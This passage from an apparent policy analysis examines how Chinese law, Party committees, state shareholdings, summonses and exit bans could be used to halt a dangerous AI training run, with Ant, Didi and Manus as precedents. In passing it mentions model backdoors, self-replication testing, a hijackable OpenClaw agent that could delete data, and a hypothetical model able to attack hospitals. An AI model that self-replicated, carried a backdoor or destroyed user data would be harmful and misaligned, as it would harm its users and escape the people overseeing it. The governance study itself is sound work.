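The Emergency Response Law is the most plausible basis for stopping a training run outright. China's legislature revised it in 2024 to fix weaknesses that the COVID-19 pandemic exposed, according to NPC Observer's *June 2024* (2024). It applies to events that occur abruptly and "cause or may potentially cause serious social harm" (NPC Standing Committee, *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)*, 2024). Unlike Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, which limits threats to human welfare to a fixed list of harms, the law leaves "serious social harm" open-ended.

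The law divides emergency management into four phases:

1. Prevention and preparedness: authorities write plans, hold drills and look for dangers.
2. Monitoring and early warning: they watch for signs of trouble and issue alerts.
3. Response and rescue: they contain the danger and help those affected.
4. Recovery and reconstruction: they repair the damage and investigate the cause.

The strongest powers apply in the third phase. After an accident, the government in charge can ban the use of equipment, close premises and suspend business activities that might worsen the harm. In a public security incident, it can also control the electricity supply in an area. Under Article 12, governments from county level upwards can requisition equipment and premises when they urgently need them, but must pay fair compensation. These powers could cover a data centre, its chips and the drives holding the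 weights.

In the Hangzhou case, the local government could act first and report the danger to higher levels. If the emergency was "especially serious", the State Council, led by the premier, would take charge and could set up a national command. A command's orders have the same legal force as those of the government that created it. No parliamentary vote is needed, and officials who already had test results could plausibly issue an order within hours.

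The harder legal question is whether anything has happened "abruptly". The developer could argue that its model has improved gradually for months and has not harmed anyone. Officials could reply that the test result revealed a sudden danger. Until an emergency occurs, they have mainly the powers of the warning phase, such as increasing surveillance, preparing rescue teams and restricting places at risk. British ministers would face the same dispute under the Civil Contingencies Act, but would more likely have to win it in court.

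China's national emergency plan, which the Party leadership and the State Council issued in February 2025, makes it easier to treat AI as an emergency. The text printed by Zhengzhou Daily (2025) classes cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents as accidents, alongside industrial and nuclear accidents. Zhang and colleagues note that the plan also lists "artificial intelligence security" with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that need broad monitoring and prevention. But the plan organises the government's response, and officials would still need a statutory power to give orders to a private company.

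In September 2025, TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, issued emergency guidelines that adapt the four phases to generative AI. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover cyberattacks that use AI, tampering with models and hidden backdoors. They also recommend automatic monitoring of prompts and outputs. The guidelines are advice to companies that provide AI services. They do not require a laboratory to stop training or specify when it should.

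### Missing thresholds and tests

Chinese rules require pre-release assessments and incident reporting, but Zhang and colleagues find that measures to reduce catastrophic risk during research and development "remain underdeveloped". No rule defines the level of hacking or biological capability at which a developer must add safeguards, and developers do not have to test for such capabilities before release. CAICT, a government-affiliated research institute, warns in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that traditional management methods fit AI poorly and that testing AI for safety is becoming harder.

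Voluntary efforts fill only part of this gap. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI proposed "yellow lines" that would trigger extra safeguards and "red lines" that could halt further development or release. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had promised in December 2024 to test models throughout their life cycle. Yet Concordia found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published risk evaluation results. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the results.

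Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require every frontier developer to adopt a written safety policy. The policy would name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them and commit the developer to particular safeguards at each threshold. The CAC would register a model only if its developer had such a policy and the model had passed tests for catastrophic risks. A 2024 draft of TC260's security requirements mentioned some of these dangers, namely self-replication, malware, and chemical and biological weapons.

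The proposal would give officials much better evidence for a halt. Its main weakness is that registration comes at the end of development and applies only to public services. A company that kept its best model to itself would never have to submit the test results. The paper also suggests putting the duty in a future AI law, which would solve this problem if the law applied from the start of training. It acknowledges that companies might underreport dangers they found themselves, and that tests may miss dangers nobody expected.

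In early 2026, Chinese authorities responded to an AI risk they had not planned for. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. The industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database in February that attackers could take the agent over, and the national cyber emergency centre warned in March that it might delete important emails and data after misunderstanding an instruction. Regulators then restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, but others could continue using and developing it.

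### Rules and plans in 2026

China's plans for a general AI law have changed direction more than once. In October 2025, Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025) described the new AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law as part of a shift away from a single comprehensive law, which had stalled. But Caixin reported that on 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised faster work on a comprehensive law and on safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. Such standards could cover training as well as public services, but Wang gave no date or details.

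Three days later the legislature amended the Emergency Response Law again. The change is minor and leaves the emergency powers as they were. According to Xinhua's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于修改《中华人民共和国突发事件应对法》等十五部法律的决定* (2026), it replaces a reference to county-level departments in Article 29, which concerns planning, with one to provincial-level departments. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that legislators at the same session also ratified an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization.

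### Challenging an order

Chinese law formally gives a developer several ways to contest a halt. It can ask for administrative reconsideration, in which officials review the decision. If a central ministry or the CAC issued the order, the developer must apply to that same body. It can then either sue or ask the State Council for a final ruling, but choosing the State Council rules out a lawsuit.

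Under the Administrative Litigation Law, a court can annul an order if officials lacked evidence, misapplied the law, broke the required procedure or abused their powers. The court normally has six months to give a first judgment. The order stays in force in the meantime unless officials agree to suspend it, or a judge finds that enforcing it would cause irreparable loss and that suspending it would not harm the public interest. If the order concerned a model that might attack hospitals, the developer would almost certainly fail to meet the public interest condition.

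Chinese courts do not hear cases about national defence or foreign affairs, or direct challenges to orders that apply generally. In practice they do not hear suits against the State Council either. The Data Security Law makes the outcome of a security review final, which lawyers generally read as ruling out both reconsideration and a lawsuit. If the CAC stopped the Hangzhou run through such a review, the developer would probably have no formal appeal.

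Article 10 of the Emergency Response Law requires emergency measures to be proportionate to the danger, and officials must choose the option that best protects the rights of people and companies. Governments must also file their emergency orders with the standing committee of the people's congress at the same level. Filing does not require a vote, whereas British emergency regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. Article 13 allows court cases to be suspended when emergency measures prevent them from going ahead.

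A developer that successfully challenges an unlawful order to stop business might not recover much. The State Compensation Law covers necessary running costs during the closure, but not lost profits. The developer might be compensated for rent, wages and perhaps idle chips, but not for losing its lead over a competitor.

Companies and individuals sometimes defeat local agencies in court, but a judge would have little freedom to question a central order on national security, because Chinese courts work under the Party's leadership. Didi accepted its fine and promised to correct its conduct instead of suing. A large AI developer would probably do the same, since it would need the CAC's approval for its next public model and could negotiate an earlier restart.

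Economic policy restrains Beijing more than the courts do. Chinese leaders want domestic companies to catch up with American ones, and the Cybersecurity Law's AI article commits the state to supporting their research. Officials who stopped a leading Chinese model would have to justify the delay to their superiors, who might care more about lost time than about a forecast of harm.

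## Communist Party and state-shareholder control of Chinese AI firms

Chinese officials can often make a company stop something without a formal order. The Communist Party has organisations inside large companies, state funds own shares in some of them, and regulators can call in managers at short notice. Officials have used these channels to stop a share listing, an app and a company sale, but there is no public example of them stopping the training of an AI model.

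Laws and company records document some of this control. News reports with unnamed sources describe much of the rest, and some is assumed, especially at young companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

### Party committees

Article 18 of China's Company Law requires companies to allow Party organisations and give them what they need to operate. The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation wherever at least three full members work. These organisations are called committees if they are large and branches if they are small.

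The powers of a company's Party committee depend on who owns the company. In a state-owned company, the committee discusses and decides major matters. In a private company, it has the vaguer job of carrying out Party policy and seeing that the company obeys the law. It cannot overrule the board, so a Party secretary at Alibaba or ByteDance has no clear legal power to stop a training run.

In practice, the secretary's influence comes from the Party. Members must carry out its decisions, and those who refuse face penalties ranging from a warning to expulsion. Some founders are members, including Alibaba's Jack Ma. Founders who are not members still depend on officials for licences, land and contracts.

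On 10 April 2018, the broadcasting regulator ordered ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for sharing jokes. The next day ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology promising to strengthen Party work at the company and increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The Party organisation's role was to help keep the company compliant after the regulator had closed the app.

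Party control is much stronger at the state telecoms companies, which run many data centres. The Party's personnel department chooses and can replace the heads of China Mobile and China Telecom. If a developer rented computing from either company, the Party could have the machines switched off without the developer's cooperation. This power would be less useful against DeepSeek, whose founder's hedge fund built its own cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips, or against Alibaba, which owns China's largest cloud business.

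### The 1% stakes in ByteDance and Alibaba

A special management share, or golden share, is a small state holding that carries special rights. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups buying such shares to ask for a stake of at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). The best-known examples are in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba.

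| | ByteDance | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary | Beijing ByteDance Technology, now Beijing Douyin Information Service | Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology |
| Date | 30 April 2021 | 4 January 2023 |
| Buyer | A company owned by three state bodies | A company under the internet regulator's investment fund |
| Price of the 1% | 2 million yuan | Not public |
| Board seat | One of three, held by Wu Shugang, a Party official | A new director, Zhou Mo, who has the same name as an official at the regulator |
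| Known rights | Approval of the editor-in-chief; votes on strategy, mergers, profits and top executives | Not public |

The three bodies behind the ByteDance stake are the state broadcaster, the Beijing city government's investment arm and a fund controlled by the internet regulator, the CAC, according to BusinessLive's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance* (2021). The two sides agreed on the stake in late 2019, well before they registered it, according to The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans*.

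At that price, ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary would be worth only 200 million yuan, about $31 million. The whole group was worth well over $100 billion, so the state was evidently buying rights rather than making an ordinary investment.

Those rights mostly concern what ByteDance publishes. The state's director must approve the appointment or dismissal of the editor-in-chief, who acts as chief censor, and can chair the content safety committee or choose its chair. He can also call a board meeting at any time. But the other two directors can outvote him on some matters, and the published terms don't give him a veto over research or computing. ByteDance said the subsidiary had no "ownership, visibility or input" into ByteDance's global operations.

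At Alibaba, the aim of state shareholding was to tighten control over content on its video service Youku and its web browser UCWeb, people involved told the Financial Times. Control over those services would give officials little say over the team that trains Alibaba's Qwen models.

If a company ignored the state director's veto, the shareholder could challenge the decision under company law. The company would face a greater threat from the CAC, which backs the shareholder and regulates the company's apps.

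No special management share is publicly known at DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu, but one might exist. Sayari (2026), a corporate data vendor, points out that Chinese company records do not label these shares, so investigators have to look for clues, such as a small state holding followed by the sudden appointment of an unfamiliar director.

### State money in AI developers

State investors have recently bought into DeepSeek. Some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined its latest funding round, which raised nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Registry records reported in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* show that the investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a partnership. China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of the partnership's money, which gives it an indirect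 stake of roughly 1.3%:

0.173 × 0.077 ≈ 0.013

An entity under Citic Securities, another state-controlled group, contributed about the same amount, and China Telecom also took part. China Mobile's stake is about the size of a special management share, but there is no public evidence that it carries a board seat or veto. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had kept control in an earlier round by leading the investment himself.

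Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, raised money in 2025 from funds backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Such shareholders can ask for information and refuse to invest again. They can stop a project only if their contracts give them that right or they win enough votes from other shareholders. A state bank or telecoms company could withhold loans or computing power, but a developer that has just raised $16 billion could keep operating for a long time without either.

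### Summonses and informal guidance

A regulatory summons, or *yuetan*, is a meeting at which officials question a company's managers and tell them what to change. The Cybersecurity Law provides for such meetings, but companies comply mainly because the same regulator can delay a product, start an investigation or have an app removed. Managers therefore have good reason to follow even an official's suggestions.

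The CAC summoned seven AI developers in September 2026, according to a report by The Information relayed in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had said on 10 September that all seven had secretly passed customers' requests to its Claude models and collected the answers. By 22 September the CAC had questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot about whether user data had reached Anthropic. The CAC had not decided on a penalty, and there was no report that either company had to stop training.

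Guidance on chips affects research more directly. In September 2025 the CAC told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had made for China, the Financial Times reported. Two months later Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips, and that some already under construction had to remove foreign ones. These measures limited which chips developers could buy but did not forbid them to train on chips they already had.

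Officials had also encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei chips, according to the Financial Times. The attempt failed for technical reasons, and DeepSeek went back to training on Nvidia chips. This unintentionally delayed a frontier project, but DeepSeek was evidently free to drop the Huawei chips when they did not work.

Chinese AI companies can also restrict their services simultaneously. During the national university entrance exams in June 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot turned off chatbot features that could answer questions from photographs, saying this was to keep the exams fair. No government order is public, so official coordination is only an assumption.

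In July 2026 officials discussed a more serious restriction with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, limiting foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and computing clusters. But according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said foreigners could still use the models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The account also said that DeepSeek and the Shanghai developer MiniMax had registered to release their models openly and license them abroad.

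### Travel limits on founders and engineers

Beijing has also made it harder for AI specialists to leave China. The Wall Street Journal reported that in early 2025 officials were advising AI executives to avoid the United States. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, summarises later Bloomberg reports that by May 2026 leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before travelling abroad, and that in September officials extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short holidays. Officials stressed that this was not a complete ban, and it is unclear how many families it covers.

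A new exit regulation came into force on 15 September. Article 4, as translated by Sinocism, lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country after a breach of export or technology-trade rules that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article limits exit bans for some other offences to three years but sets no limit for this one.

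Song and Guan, of the law firm Han Kun, say officials cannot use the rule against someone solely because of their job or employer, and must give written notice of the facts (Han Kun, 2026). The reported approval system seems to apply to people who have broken no rule, so it must have some other basis, perhaps internal instructions to companies. Officials told Global Times that the regulation would not affect ordinary travel (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities*, 2026).

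Travel limits would help to enforce a halt, though they don't themselves stop anyone from training a model. They would make it hard for the team to start again abroad and would keep its founder within reach of the police.

### Control at five developers

| Developer | Party organisation | Special management share | State investors | Recent pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Documented | Documented, in a media subsidiary | No controlling stake known | Summons and travel approval reported |
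| ByteDance | Documented | Documented, in its main Chinese subsidiary | Documented, through the 1% stake | Chip guidance and talks on foreign access reported |
| DeepSeek | Assumed | None known | Documented | Summons and travel approval reported |
| Moonshot | Assumed | None known | Unclear | Summons reported |
| Zhipu | Assumed | None known | Documented | Summons and talks on foreign access reported |

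The assumptions about Party organisations are fairly safe, since a company with hundreds of Chinese graduates almost certainly employs three Party members. It is much less certain that a Party branch knows what a research team is doing.

### Ant, Didi and Manus

Ant Group was about to raise more than $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong when Jack Ma, who controlled it, criticised financial regulators in a speech on 24 October 2020. Four agencies summoned Ma and two executives on 2 November. The next day, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, which was due on 5 November, and cited the summons as one of its reasons. Ma was then not seen in public until January 2021. Regulators made Ant restructure and, in 2023, fined it 7.12 billion yuan, but its payment app, Alipay, kept running throughout.

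Didi's case shows that a company may ignore an informal warning. The CAC had suggested that the ride-hailing company delay its New York listing, the Wall Street Journal reported, but Didi went ahead on 30 June 2021. Within four days, the CAC imposed the restrictions described earlier, and Didi left the New York exchange in 2022. The punishment was expensive, but it came after the listing that officials had wanted to delay.

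Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent that can browse the web and write reports, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until it moved to Singapore in summer 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought the start-up on 29 December for more than $2 billion. China soon began an investigation and blocked the deal in April 2026. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, reportedly issued the order (Telecompaper, *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication*).

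Meta cut Manus staff off from its internal data in early June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that the founders sought $1 billion to buy the company back. On 11 August, seven and a half months after the sale, Manus announced that it was becoming independent again. Most users could keep using the service.

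China thus reversed a deal between Meta, an American company, and Manus, which was based in Singapore. Its leverage over Meta probably included the billions of dollars that Chinese advertisers spend on Facebook and Instagram each year. But China had not stopped Manus from leaving, and the order did not stop Manus from developing its agent.

Since 1 July 2026, a new regulation has made such a move harder by allowing the central government to review foreign investments and transfers of assets abroad that may affect national security. The government can order investors to sell their shares or stop investing, The Jerusalem Post reports. An official who wanted to keep model weights in China might treat sending them to a foreign subsidiary as a transfer of assets, though the rules do not specify which transfers they prohibit.

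| Case | First known warning or trigger | Time until officials acted | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2020 | Ma's speech | 9 days to the summons, 1 more to the suspension | Share listing | Payments and lending |
| Didi, 2021 | New York listing | 2 days to the first restriction, 4 to the app-store order | New users and downloads | Rides for existing users |
| Manus, 2026 | Sale to Meta | About 4 months to the order | Foreign ownership | The service and its development |

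In these cases, anyone could see whether the company had complied, because share trading and app store listings are public. If officials halted a training run, they would need inspectors or data centre records to know that it had not resumed.

The nearest Chinese precedent for stopping research comes from biology. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Within days of the announcement, too late to prevent the births, the science ministry ordered the people involved to suspend their research. A court later sent He Jiankui to prison.

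### Whether Beijing could stop any project within hours

There is a strong case that the Party could halt a training run quickly. The leading developers are in a few Chinese cities, and their founders live in the country. A senior official could telephone a founder, send local police to the data centre and summon the managers the same evening. No court is likely to intervene, and few founders would refuse after what happened to Ma. In the earlier example of a Hangzhou company that refuses to stop training a dangerous model, officials might need an hour or two to reach the founder, and engineers might need a few more to save the weights and shut down the run.

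But that estimate starts only once the leadership has decided to act, and officials may know very little about work inside a company. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude that it attributed to Alibaba between May and July 2026. Alibaba has a Party committee and a subsidiary with a state shareholder, yet the CAC reportedly summoned the company only after Anthropic published the figure in September. Officials may have known earlier and acted only when it became embarrassing. But if they missed that much traffic to an American company, they could also miss a worrying test result that never leaves the laboratory.

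Local governments could also delay a halt. Cities compete for AI companies and invest in them, so city officials have reasons to play down a danger. Companies seem to value local protection. When Tencent discussed its special management share, it wanted the holder to be a body from its home city of Shenzhen instead of the Beijing-based fund, according to The Irish Times. Bilibili, a video company, wanted a shareholder from Shanghai. Local support matters less once national leaders take a personal interest. Hangzhou, for example, could not save the listing of Ant, one of its most important companies.

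Competition with the United States is probably a bigger obstacle to a halt. The October export proposal did not restrict foreigners' online access to Chinese models, although officials had discussed limiting it in July. Limits would have lost Chinese developers customers at a time when many foreign companies were switching to their cheaper models. Stopping a leading training run would do more damage, especially if American companies continued with theirs.

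China's leaders might also not want to halt AI development. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities and called for safe and controllable systems, but he also wanted China to catch up in the underlying technology. Leaders would probably act fastest if a model threatened the Party's control, for example by breaking into government networks or spreading banned political material. They might wait much longer if the evidence was a laboratory test that pointed to a possible accident months away.

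Beijing may have stopped a training run even though there is no public example, because officials can give the order by telephone and the company has every reason to keep quiet about it. This secrecy would be a problem if China wanted other countries to stop as well, because they could not easily confirm that China had done so.
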